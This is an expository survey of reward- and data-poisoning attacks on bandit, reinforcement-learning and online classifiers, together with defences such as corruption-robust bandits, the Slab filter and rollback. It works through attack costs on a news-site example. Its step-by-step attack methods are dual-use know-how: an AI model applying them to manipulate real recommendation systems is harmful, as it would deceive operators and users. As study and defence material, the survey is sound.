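Suppose a news website has $K$ articles and shows one of them to each visitor. The site's algorithm gets a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Each article has a fixed click rate, which the algorithm isn't given. Researchers call this a stochastic bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and call the options arms. The algorithm has to both explore, by trying articles it has little data on, and exploit, by showing the article that looks best so far.

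Regret in a bandit problem is the reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best option. If option $a$ has average reward $\mu_a$ and the learner chooses it $N_a$ times in $T$ rounds, the expected regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{a} (\mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a].$$

Good algorithms keep this sum growing only like $\log T$, because they explore less as they learn more. Two of the most popular are $\epsilon$-greedy and UCB, which stands for upper confidence bound. The first chooses the option with the highest average so far, except in a small and shrinking share of rounds when it picks at random. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average $\hat\mu_a$ and chooses the option with the highest value of

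$$\hat\mu_a + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards.

### The argument from low regret

Suppose the site has two articles with click rates of 0.8 and 0.3, and the attacker wants it to show the worse one, the target. The attack works as follows:

1. Whenever the algorithm shows the better article, the attacker lowers the reward by 0.6. Its average reward now appears to be 0.2. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone.
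2. The algorithm therefore has an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best option, by 0.1.
3. In this altered problem, each showing of the other article adds 0.1 to the regret. If the regret over 100,000 rounds is 50, the algorithm shows the other article at most 500 times.
4. The attacker alters rewards only in those rounds, so the total cost is at most $500 \times 0.6 = 300$.

The site shows the target at least 99,500 times and loses about 49,750 of the 80,000 clicks it could have expected, although the algorithm's own records show that it performed very well.

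More generally, if the target trails by $\Delta$ and the attacker wants it to lead by $m$, the attacker needs to change the feedback by a total of at most $(\Delta+m)/m$ times the regret in the altered problem. In the example this is six times the regret, so an algorithm with half the regret could be attacked with half the total change.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* for any algorithm whose regret grows like $\log T$. The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards then also grows only like $\log T$. They also explain that the attacker lowers the other rewards instead of raising the target's because a successful attack makes the learner choose the target almost every time, so the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round. In the example, adding 0.6 to the target's reward each time would require a total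 change of at least 59,700.

The reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, so the attacker can't subtract 0.6 from it. Deleting three out of every four clicks on the better article, about 300 in total, would have the same average effect.

### What the attacker still needs

This attacker doesn't need the update rule, the current parameters or any future data, but does need three other things.

- **Control of the feedback.** The attacker must see which option the learner chose and change the reward before the learner receives it. Jun and colleagues point out that large systems often choose articles, collect clicks and update the policy in separate components, so an intruder could interfere where the data passes between them.
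- **A limit on the gap between the options.** Lowering the reward by 0.4 would leave the better article at 0.4, still ahead of the target's 0.3. The algorithm would settle on the better article, and the attacker would pay about 40,000 for nothing.
- **A learner that accepts the altered rewards.** The argument fails if a filter discards them, or if the learner's low regret doesn't extend to the altered problem.

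### Estimating the gap during the attack

An attacker who doesn't know the average rewards can estimate them, because the original rewards pass through the attacker's hands. Jun and colleagues' attacker keeps a separate average of the original rewards for each option and allows for an error of

$$\beta(N) = 2\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\,\log\!\Big(\pi N\sqrt{K/(3\delta)}\Big)}$$

after $N$ observations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every average stays within this distance of the truth throughout the attack. Against $\epsilon$-greedy, the attacker lowers each reward just enough to keep the chosen option's recorded average at least $2\beta$ below the target's. The algorithm then chooses other options only when it explores at random.

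Against UCB, the attacker keeps the other averages lower by an extra margin $\Delta_0$. UCB chooses another option only if its bonus is large enough to make up for this margin, so it does so at most about

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times per option. If the attacker knows $T$ in advance, the best margin grows like $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, and the total cost then grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$. This is cheaper than the general attack, so knowing the algorithm does save the attacker something.

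In simulations with two options, $\epsilon$-greedy chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without an attack. UCB chose the worse option in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without one. Jun and colleagues put no upper limit on each alteration, and their attack on UCB relied on a very large one near the start. An attacker couldn't make such a large alteration on a news site, where the largest possible change is one click.

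Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack for an unknown algorithm. Whenever the learner chooses an option $a$ other than the target $a^*$, the attacker subtracts the largest plausible gap between them:

$$\big[\hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_{a^*} + \beta(N_a) + \beta(N_{a^*})\big]_+,$$

where the averages are those of the original rewards and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With two options, noise of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance for error $\beta$ is 0.31 after one observation and 0.05 after a hundred. The attacker therefore takes off too much at first and less later. Liu and Shroff's theorem covers any algorithm that has logarithmic regret with probability at least $1-\delta$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learner chooses the target in nearly every round, and the attacker's cost is logarithmic.

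The theorem is less general than it sounds, because guarantees of logarithmic regret usually assume that each option's average reward is fixed. In this attack, the altered averages drift as the attacker's estimates improve, and the target's lead shrinks towards zero. An algorithm could have low regret whenever the averages are fixed and still choose the other options more often than the theorem allows. An attacker could reduce this risk by always keeping the target ahead by a fixed margin, as Jun and colleagues do against UCB.

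Liu and Shroff also compared their attack, which doesn't require knowing the algorithm, with Jun and colleagues' specialised attacks. Over 100,000 rounds, it changed the rewards by slightly more in total than the specialised attack on $\epsilon$-greedy, but by much more than the one on UCB.

Many sites collect clicks during the day and update the algorithm at night, so an attacker can see a whole batch before altering any of it. Liu and Shroff tested this kind of attack on 1,000 rounds of stored data with five options, this time for an attacker who knew the algorithm. All the attacks succeeded. The alterations came to less than 2% of the size of the original rewards for UCB and less than 10% for $\epsilon$-greedy.

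### How low the cost can go

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proved that any successful attack on UCB must change the rewards by a total of at least about $\sqrt{\log T}$, which is almost as much as the best known attack changes them. The paper also suggests that UCB may be the easiest popular algorithm to exploit, because it makes no random choices.

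The minimum attack cost is much higher when one method must work on a wider range of learners. Some bandit algorithms do not assume that rewards come from fixed distributions, and their regret grows like $T^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at least one half. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) showed that any attack that succeeds on every algorithm with this regret must have a cost at least on the order of $T^\alpha$ on some of them. For 100,000 rounds, $\sqrt T$ is about 316, while $\log T$ is about 12. These figures omit constants, so they are not actual costs, but they are consistent with the earlier argument that attack cost rises with the learner's regret.

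### Reinforcement learning

A bandit learner's choice affects only its immediate reward. In reinforcement learning, the choice also affects the situation the learner faces at its next choice. For example, if the goal is to keep people reading a site, the learner has to account for how each article will influence what they read afterwards. The learner's policy gives an action (such as an article to show) for each state (such as what the visitor has read so far).

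To make a target policy $\pi_\dagger$ look best, the attacker has to make every departure from it unattractive, including departures that only pay off later. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, start from an attacker who knows the environment and lowers the reward of each other action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\Delta(s,a) = \left[Q(s,a) - V(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]_+.$$

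Here $V(s)$ is the expected future reward of following the target policy from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of taking action $a$ once and then following the target policy. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is what the learner would gain by departing from the policy. The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the target policy clearly better, and $\mu(s)$ measures how often a learner that departs from the policy in $s$ visits that state. With only one state and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives the 0.6 reduction in the news example.

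Rakhsha and colleagues' main attack, U2, is for an attacker who doesn't know the rewards, how actions lead from one state to another, or the learning algorithm. It requires a long series of learners that start from scratch, such as virtual assistants that each adapt to a different user.

The attacker gives the first learners random rewards of 0 or 1, like coin flips. All policies are then equally good, but a learner can't establish this until it has tried every action in every state often enough. While it explores, the attacker records the real rewards and transitions. The attacker works out which environments are consistent with the records, chooses reward reductions large enough to work in all of them, and applies the same reductions to every later learner. Each later learner therefore faces a fixed altered problem, which avoids the drift in Liu and Shroff's attack.

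The theorem gives an upper bound on the attacker's average cost per step. One part of the bound accounts for exploration and shrinks roughly like $(\log L)/L$ as the number of learners $L$ grows. The other part shrinks as each learner runs longer, and exceeds the bound for a fully informed attacker by only a small amount that depends on a tolerance $m$.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove this but report no experiments, and the amount of exploration required can be enormous. Consider a small environment with five states, two actions, rewards with a range of 1, noise of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose there are a million learners, $m$ is 0.1 and the allowed failure probability $p$ is 0.05. Under the published stopping rule, the attacker has to observe each state-action pair at least 2.5 billion times before starting the real attack. A less cautious attacker could probably start much sooner,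 but the theorem wouldn't cover that attack.

The attacker also knows the environment's possible states and actions, its discount factor and its noise level, and can replace every reward. The theorem assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability. If learners could avoid part of the environment, the attacker might never find out what happens there.

Knowing the learner's internal state can make an attack much faster. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares attackers who adapt to the learner's progress with attackers who don't. Under mild conditions, the number of steps needed grows polynomially with the number of states for adaptive attackers and exponentially for the others. The paper also proves that an attacker cannot succeed if each alteration has to stay below a certain size. Rakhsha and colleagues'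 result, by contrast, concerns average costs over a very long time, so an attacker who doesn't know the learner's internal state has time to wait.

The theorems on unknown algorithms also assume that changing the reward of one action does not affect the learner's estimates for the others. Many practical learners instead predict rewards from shared features. Suppose a linear model predicts clicks from an article's features, and the target's features lie exactly halfway between those of two other articles. The target's predicted click rate is then halfway between theirs and can never be the highest, however the attacker changes the rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) derives a condition for when an attack on this kind of linear reinforcement learner can succeed with limited changes to the rewards.

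### Experiments on deep reinforcement learning

The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) reports attacks on four algorithms that train a policy network directly, in five simulated tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged figure walk. The attacker learns about the environment only by watching the learner, and can alter the recorded states, actions or rewards before each update. The attacker can poison only a limited number of updates, and the size of the change in each is also limited.

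The attacker can poison only a limited number of updates, so it has to decide which ones are worth poisoning. At each update, it calculates how much the best available alteration would change the learner's next policy. It considers only the next policy because later data does not exist yet. If the attacker can poison 100 of the remaining 1,000 updates, it poisons the current one only if the calculated change is among the largest tenth so far. To choose the alteration, the attacker trains a separate network on the true rewards to estimate how good each state is for the learner.

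On average over ten runs, this attack nearly always reduced the learner's reward more than one that altered data in the same way but at random times. Completely random alterations often did little and sometimes helped the learner. On two tasks, the attacker also taught the learner to always move right.

Sun and colleagues also tested a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the policy's parameters and trains a surrogate on the same data as the learner. It was less effective than the white-box version but still did harm. However, this attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses, so the experiment doesn't show that the argument from low regret extends to neural networks. The algorithms tested also have no comparable guarantee of low regret in such tasks.

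### Learners that tolerate some corruption

While some researchers were proving that any good bandit algorithm is vulnerable, others were designing algorithms that withstand corrupted rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) was motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. In each round of its model, the learner first sets a probability for each option. The adversary sees these probabilities and may change the reward of any option before the learner draws its choice. The total corruption $C$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward, whether or not the learner chooses that option.

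Standard algorithms do badly in this model because they rely on a few early observations. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. The adversary can make it drop the best option by corrupting on the order of $\log T$ early rounds.

Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of the elimination algorithm side by side and choose at random which copy to use in each round. A copy that takes part in one round out of 16 receives on average only a sixteenth of the corruption. It learns slowly but more reliably, and when it drops an option, the faster copies drop it too. The expected regret is at most on the order of

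$$\sum_{a\neq a_{\text{best}}}\frac{KC+\log T}{\mu_{\text{best}}-\mu_a}\,\log(KT).$$

The damage grows in proportion to $C$, which the learner doesn't need to know. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that an algorithm with the best possible regret on clean data cannot avoid this proportional damage. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improved the bound, also without requiring the learner to know $C$. Other researchers extended such guarantees to pairwise comparisons and groups of cooperating learners, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extended them to learners that show ranked lists.

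These guarantees are consistent with the attacks because the two lines of work make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and measure corruption differently. In the news example, an attacker who sees the choice alters 500 rewards by a total of 300. One who must act before a random draw doesn't know in which rounds the better article will be chosen, so keeping its average at 0.2 means lowering its reward in all 100,000 rounds. The total corruption $C$ is then 60,000, and a guarantee that allows damage in proportion to $C$ is too weak to be useful. The defence depends on random choice. UCB's choices are predictable, so even an adversary who moves first can alter just the rounds in which the better article will be chosen, and $C$ is again about 300.

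*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) considers defences against the stronger attacker, who sees the choice first. If the learner knows a limit $C$ on the attacker's total alterations, it can keep its regret to the order of

$$\frac{K}{\Delta}\log T + KC,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best options. For two options and $C=300$, the second term is 600, far below the 49,750 clicks that the unprotected site lost. If the learner doesn't know the limit, one of the paper's algorithms has regret of about $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$.

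This is consistent with the argument from low regret, which applies to every learner, because an attack with a budget of 300 works in the example only if the learner's regret in the altered problem is at most 50. A learner that withstands such an attack must therefore have regret of more than 50 in that problem, even when the rewards come from it naturally and nobody is attacking. For the learner that doesn't know $C$, this extra regret is visible in the bound, which contains $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 450, even when $C$ is zero. Operators can therefore protect a bandit learner only by giving up some of its performance on clean data or by making its feedback harder to alter. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) takes the second approach, with a learner that can verify a limited amount of its data.

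### Fake users and fake records

The attacks that need little tampering depend on altering other people's feedback after seeing the learner's choice. Someone who has broken into the site's data system might be able to do this, but someone who only runs fake accounts cannot. A fake visitor sees which article the site has shown before deciding whether to click, but controls only that one visit.

This restriction changes the cost completely. Suppose a share $p$ of all visits come from fake accounts that click on the target and never on the better article. The target's recorded click rate is $0.3(1-p)+p$, and the other article's is $0.8(1-p)$. The target leads only if

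$$p > 0.5\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac13.$$

The attacker therefore needs more than 33,000 fake visits in 100,000 rounds, instead of 300 deleted clicks. The number needed now grows in proportion to $T$, because fake visitors can't choose to appear only when the site shows the better article. Fake visitors have a little more control in search advertising. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that search to trigger a competitor's advertisement and then don't click on it.

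*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) studies an attacker who can't alter genuine feedback but can insert a limited number of false records, each containing a choice and a reward within the normal range. The paper's attacks still succeed, and the number of false records they need grows more slowly than $T$. In the news example, inserting three false records of "shown but not clicked" for every genuine showing would lower the better article's average from 0.8 to 0.2. For 500 genuine showings, this takes 1,500 false records, five times the number of clicks the intruder had to delete.

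These attacks need more access than a fake account provides, because the attacker, rather than the site, chooses the article for each false record. The paper also assumes that the learner accepts every record without filtering or auditing. A simple check against the site's log of what it displayed might expose the false records, unless the attacker could also alter the log.

Limits on the reward matter most when the target is very unpopular. If almost nobody clicks on the target, lowering the other rewards to zero doesn't put it clearly ahead. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) analyses this problem for a UCB learner that starts from stored data, which the attacker can poison beforehand. If $\rho$ is how far the target's score must stay above the lowest possible reward and $R$ is the range of rewards, the main terms of the cost are

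$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

The first term is the number of poisoned records needed to make the target look better, and the second is the number needed to make the other options look worse. At the best choice of $\rho$, two-thirds of the poisoned records go to the target, and the total grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. For two options, click rewards with $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 rounds, the total is about 12,000 poisoned records.

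Other attackers don't change the rewards. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the attacker changes the learner's choice before it takes effect, and the amount of manipulation needed again grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Learning to Attack* includes an attack on the learner's information, which is guaranteed to work only if the surrogate is accurate enough. Both attackers also need a position inside the system.

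Outsiders with fake accounts can attack with less effort if they know more about the learner. If a site uses active arm elimination and has just added a new article, a burst of fake visits during the first few hundred rounds could make the site drop that article permanently. The attacker has to know that the site uses an elimination algorithm and when it starts learning about the article.

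## Filtering the incoming data

An operator who must accept data from strangers can still refuse to train on some of it. Most filters look for outliers, on the assumption that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that attackers can evade these filters by placing poisoned examples close to one another or by optimising them to avoid detection.

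*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks on offline learners that were designed to evade filters and got past a broad range of common ones. With only 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences. A filter's strength therefore depends on how much harm an attacker can do with the examples it accepts, which are called its feasible set.

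### How accepted examples move the model

Wang and colleagues worked this out for online logistic regression with a constant learning rate $\eta$ and an attacker who knows the filter exactly. Since $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$ produce the same update, a single vector $z=yx$ describes the effect of an example:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{1+e^{\theta_t^\top z_t}}\,z_t.$$

The fraction is always positive, so an accepted example pushes the model in the direction of its $z$. We can draw a filter by marking the point $z$ for every example it accepts, which leaves positive examples where they are and moves negative ones to the opposite side of the origin.

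Wang and colleagues test each filter with a method they call the Simplistic Attack. The attacker lets the learner finish the clean stream and then adds examples that point from the current model straight at the target model $\theta^\dagger$:

$$z_t = \gamma\,(\theta^\dagger-\theta_t).$$

The number $\gamma$ is small enough that $z_t$ stays within the size limit and the model does not overshoot. Each example removes a fraction of the remaining distance, about $\eta\gamma/2$ when the model is close to the target. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ this fraction is 2.5%, so every 91 examples reduce the distance by a factor of ten. To get within a distance $\epsilon$ of a target of length $\lambda$, the attacker needs about $C\log(\lambda/\epsilon)$ examples, where $C$ depends on the learning rate and the size limit.

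The attacker's examples get shorter as the model approaches the target, so the attack works only if the filter accepts very short vectors. This leads to three regimes.

A fast attack is possible if the feasible set contains a line segment that starts at the origin and runs in the attacker's direction. The attacker can then always find a vector of the right length.

No attack is possible, however many poisoned examples are used, if all the accepted vectors lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the direction from the starting model to the target. The model's total movement is a sum of accepted vectors with positive weights, and any such sum stays within the cone of directions that the region covers.

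In the intermediate case, the filter accepts some vectors in the attacker's direction but no short ones. Suppose a model's single parameter is 0.5, the attacker's target is 1 and the learning rate is 1. If the filter accepts every $z$ up to 10, one example with $z\approx1.63$ reaches the target. If it accepts only $z=10$, each example barely changes the parameter because the model already classifies it confidently. Wang and colleagues calculate that the attacker then needs at least 8 examples, or at least 551 if the filter accepts only $z=20$. These minimums assume that every step is as large as the first, but the steps shrink, so the attacker actually needs more than 200 and about 1.2 million examples, respectively. If the filter accepts only $z=2.5$, the first example moves the parameter past the target to 1.06, and the attacker can't send any example that would bring it back.

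### Four filters

The simplest filter accepts an example if its input satisfies $\|x\|\le R$. The accepted inputs form a ball around the origin, which contains short vectors in every direction, so the Simplistic Attack works for any target. A smaller $R$ slows the attack, since $C$ grows roughly like $1/R$, but it also excludes clean examples.

The second defence is a trusted annotator. The attacker supplies an input within the size limit, and the annotator $g$ supplies the label, so only examples of the form $(x,g(x))$ reach the learner. The drawing depends on the annotator. If $g$ checks which side of a plane through the origin the input is on, the drawing is the half-ball on the annotator's side of the plane. The attacker cannot push the model directly against the annotator's rule but can quickly push it in any direction within the half-ball. The spam full of ordinary words in the first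 section worked similarly, with honest labels. More generally, the annotator is a safe defence against a particular target if the labels keep every $z$ inside a convex region that avoids the attacker's direction.

The third filter measures the distance to the class centre. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positive and negative inputs, it accepts an example when

$$\|x-\mu_y\| \le \tau.$$

The drawing has two balls of radius $\tau$, one centred at $\mu_+$ and the other at $-\mu_-$. If $\tau$ is larger than the distance from the origin to the nearer centre, one ball contains the origin and a fast attack is possible. Safety is guaranteed only if both balls lie behind the plane that passes through the origin perpendicular to the attacker's direction. For example, if the line from the origin to each centre makes a 60-degree angle with the direction opposite the attacker's, the guarantee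 holds only while $\tau$ is at most half the distance from the origin to the nearer centre.

The Slab filter measures distance only along the line between the class centres. With $\beta=\mu_+-\mu_-$, it accepts an example when

$$|\beta^\top(x-\mu_y)| \le \tau.$$

Its drawing is two flat slabs at right angles to $\beta$, cut off only by the size limit. Suppose the classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, so that both slabs end up on the same side. If

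$$\tau \le \beta^\top\mu_+ \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le -\beta^\top\mu_-,$$

no accepted vector points backwards along $\beta$, and the attacker cannot reach any target that requires the model to move that way. If $\tau$ is larger than either number, one slab contains the origin and the Simplistic Attack works.

Wang and colleagues centred their data, so the origin is the average of all the inputs. For handwritten ones and sevens, this average would be a blurred mixture of the two digits. Their centroid and Slab filters are in the fast-attack regime if they accept this average input under either label.

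An invented example shows why Slab can exclude the origin without losing much clean data. Suppose inputs have 100 features, the class centres lie at $1$ and $-1$ on the first feature, and every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise adds up across features, so a typical clean example is about 5 away from its centre, while the origin is only 1 away. A centroid filter that excludes the origin would therefore reject nearly all clean examples. Slab measures distance only along the first feature, so it can exclude the origin and still keep about 95% of them.

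### Testing the filters

Wang and colleagues tested three of the filters. They left out the annotator because they had no suitable labelling functions for their data.

| Dataset | Features | Clean stream, semi-online | Poisoned examples, semi-online | Total stream, fully-online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer measurements | 9 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
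| MNIST ones and sevens | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST bags and sandals | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the semi-online test, the attacker put all the poison at the end and tried to turn the clean model into its exact opposite. Wang and colleagues compared the Simplistic Attack with a greedy attack, which chose each example to bring the next model as close as possible to the target, and with a version of Wang and Chaudhuri's gradient attack. With loose filters, all three usually came close to reversing the model. The gradient attack typically did best. One of Koh and colleagues' offline attacks was ineffective because it ignored the order of the data.

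The three regimes appeared roughly where the theory predicted. The size limit was the weakest defence. Slab had the widest range of safe thresholds and could block the attack while keeping 70–80% of the clean data. Some strict filters stopped attacks that the theory predicted would be fast, but only because the learning rate was low. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 0.01 or 0.05 to 1, the same number of poisoned examples was enough for the attacks to succeed.

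In the fully-online test, the learner started from zero and the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, at random positions. Slab again gave the lowest error on all four datasets. The centroid filter did better than the size limit on every dataset except the film reviews. When the attacker supplied 20% of the stream, Slab still kept the error low, and the centroid filter typically kept it below that share.

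The best thresholds mostly kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. A stricter filter can backfire because the attacker, who knows the rule, loses no examples to it. If a share $p$ of the stream is poisoned and the filter keeps a share $q$ of the clean examples, the poisoned share of what the learner trains on is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

If 10% of the incoming data is poisoned and all of the poison passes the filter, poison makes up 11% of the remaining data when the filter keeps 90% of the clean data, 14% when it keeps 70%, and 27% when it keeps 30%.

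### Poisoning races against learning

A filter may allow a fast attack on the final model without allowing many errors over the whole stream, because clean examples keep repairing the damage. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks. In both, the learning rate is 1, the only filter is a size limit of 1, and the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the easy task, the input is either $1$ or $-1$ and the label is its sign. The model has one parameter and is correct whenever that parameter is positive. A poisoned example can push a positive parameter no lower than $-0.5$, and a single clean example then makes it positive again. The attacker can therefore cause at most one error per poisoned example, plus possibly one at the start, so the model misclassifies at most about 10% of clean examples.

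The hard task has 10,000 features. Each clean input has a single non-zero feature, equal to $1$ or $-1$, and the label is again its sign. A clean example therefore gives the model information about only one feature, and each feature is non-zero on average once every 10,000 clean examples.

The attacker waits for ten clean examples and then attacks 1,000 features at once, choosing ones whose weights are not yet negative. The poisoned vector has the value $-1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about $-0.03$, for each of these features, so its length is 1 and it passes the filter. Ten clean examples raise the sum of all the weights by at most 5.2 (0.52 each), while the poisoned example lowers it by at least 15.8, so most of the weights are negative most of the time. With probability above 99%, the model misclassifies at least half of the first million clean examples, which is no better than guessing.

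In the experiments too, poison did the least harm on the breast-cancer data, which has few features and is easy to learn. On the film reviews, weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. An operator can therefore make a system more resistant by filtering more strictly or by helping it learn faster from clean data, for example with better features.

The Slab filter could reject the poisoned examples in the hard task without losing any clean data. It would give each clean example a score of exactly zero, because all the positive examples are equally far along the line between the centres. The task therefore doesn't show that every filter would fail on such data. An attacker who knew about the Slab filter would choose different examples, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

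### How far the results extend

These results depend heavily on clean starting data. Wang and colleagues calculated the class centres from 100 to 5,000 examples that the attacker could not alter, and never updated them. A spam filter with fixed centres would slowly go out of date and begin to reject legitimate new kinds of mail. If the operator retrains the centres on incoming mail, the attacker can poison the filter too.

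Slab's guarantee also covers only targets that require the model to move backwards along $\beta$. In the 100-feature example, the attacker could leave the first weight alone and make another weight three times as large, which would raise the error rate from about 2% to 26%. Wang and colleagues' gradient attack could have found such models, because it was designed simply to raise the loss, but it still did little damage where the theory predicted safety. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack, with at most 200 poisoned examples.

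An attacker who wants to change the answer on one chosen email doesn't need to raise the overall error. Wang and colleagues left such targeted attacks, backdoors and neural networks for future work. If the learner updates a whole neural network, the drawing would keep changing because the features change during training.

### Guarantees without clean starting data

Some filters can start without a clean sample. The filter in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the operator know an upper limit $k$ on the number of outliers. It keeps a list of the $k+1$ largest gradients so far and skips any example whose gradient is more than twice as large as the smallest on the list. At least one gradient on the list must come from a clean example, so the filter never accepts a gradient more than twice as large as the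 largest clean one.

They measure regret on the clean examples alone. If $D$ is the width of the region that the model must stay in and $G$ is the largest clean gradient, online gradient descent with this filter has regret of at most

$$2DG\left(\sqrt T+2k+\sqrt k+2\right).$$

For a stream of 10,000 examples, this bound is about 2% of the largest possible excess loss if there are no outliers, 6% if there are 100 and 47% if there are 1,000. Van Erven and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can avoid a penalty proportional to the number of outliers $k$, so the guarantee becomes weak when the attacker controls a fixed share of the stream. Like other regret guarantees, it doesn't protect the final model.

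Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, removed the need to confine the model to a fixed region. Without such a limit, learners that adapt quickly can be very fragile. In one demonstration, reversing 20 gradients out of 400 made a standard learner's parameter move away from the correct value exponentially fast. Their method shortens any gradient longer than $G$ and adds a regulariser that offsets the remaining corruption. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret against a fixed model $u$ is at most on the order of

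$$\|u\|\,G\left(\sqrt T+k\right).$$

About $\sqrt T$ corrupted examples, or 100 in a stream of 10,000, therefore do almost no harm. This version must be given both $k$ and $G$. If $G$ is unknown, there is an additional penalty of $(\|u\|^2+G^2)k$.

Much stronger guarantees are possible if every label is correct. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies learners that may decline to answer, and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved the guarantees. The attacker may insert any number of inputs, but a reliable process labels them, as with the trusted annotator. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer, but for declining only if the input was clean. It tracks the classifiers that agree with all the labels so far and declines when either answer would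 leave too many of them possible.

If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it makes at most

$$\frac{d\,\log(1+T)}{\log(4/3)}$$

mistakes and is expected to decline at most two clean inputs. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. For $d=10$ and a million inputs, this allows about 480 mistakes, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

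If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution and the attacker fixes the insertions in advance, both kinds of error can stay on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 3,200 in the same example. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this trade-off is the best possible. Their bound for attackers who react to the learner is much weaker. For linear classifiers with $p$ features, it includes a term of $p^5\log^5T$, which far exceeds the number of inputs when there are ten features and a million inputs. All these results assume that one of the available classifiers labels everything correctly, which is unlikely for spam because users disagree about what they want to receive.

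### Checking and undoing updates

An operator can judge each example by its effect on the model rather than by its appearance. The simplest way is to train a copy of the model on the new data and compare its accuracy on trusted examples with that of the old model. This check can miss an attack. When Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 successive tasks in an image-recognition test, accuracy looked stable, but a score based on changes to the model's parameters rose sharply at each attack.

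The defence calculates this score from the last two updates. A large latest update could come from a poisoned task or from a clean one that corrects earlier poison, so the score removes the influence of everything before the last two tasks and measures how well those two agree. If the score is much higher than its recent average, the system discards both updates and restores the model from before them, because the score does not show which task was poisoned.

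The method detected every attack in tests on two image collections. On one of them, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. For linear regression with $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, Hu and Duan proved that, for fixed $K$, the final error shrinks roughly like $K^2/T$ as $T$ grows.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who keeps poisoning a fixed share of the tasks. Hu and Duan proved that methods of this kind cannot guarantee convergence if such an attacker also shifts the pattern of the data, because the shift can look exactly like a genuine change. An attacker could also exploit rollback. Each alarm discards two tasks, so triggering one at every second task could stop the system from learning anything.

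If the operator discovers the poison much later, rolling back would also discard everything the model has learned since. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) studies how to remove the influence of chosen examples while online gradient descent continues. The method that needs less computation relies on later updates to shrink an example's influence, as in the running estimate, and adds just enough random noise to hide what remains.

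The noise is useful for privacy but does little against poison, since it doesn't move the model back towards where it would have been without the deleted data. The second method is more suitable because it moves the model towards a solution calculated without that data, though it needs more computation. For strongly convex losses (those whose curvature is at least some positive constant everywhere), both methods have regret on the order of $\log T+k^2d$ for $k$ deletions and $d$ parameters. *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (2025) also proves logarithmic regret for such losses when deletion requests can arrive at any time. These methods need a list of examples to delete, so the operator has to find the poison first.

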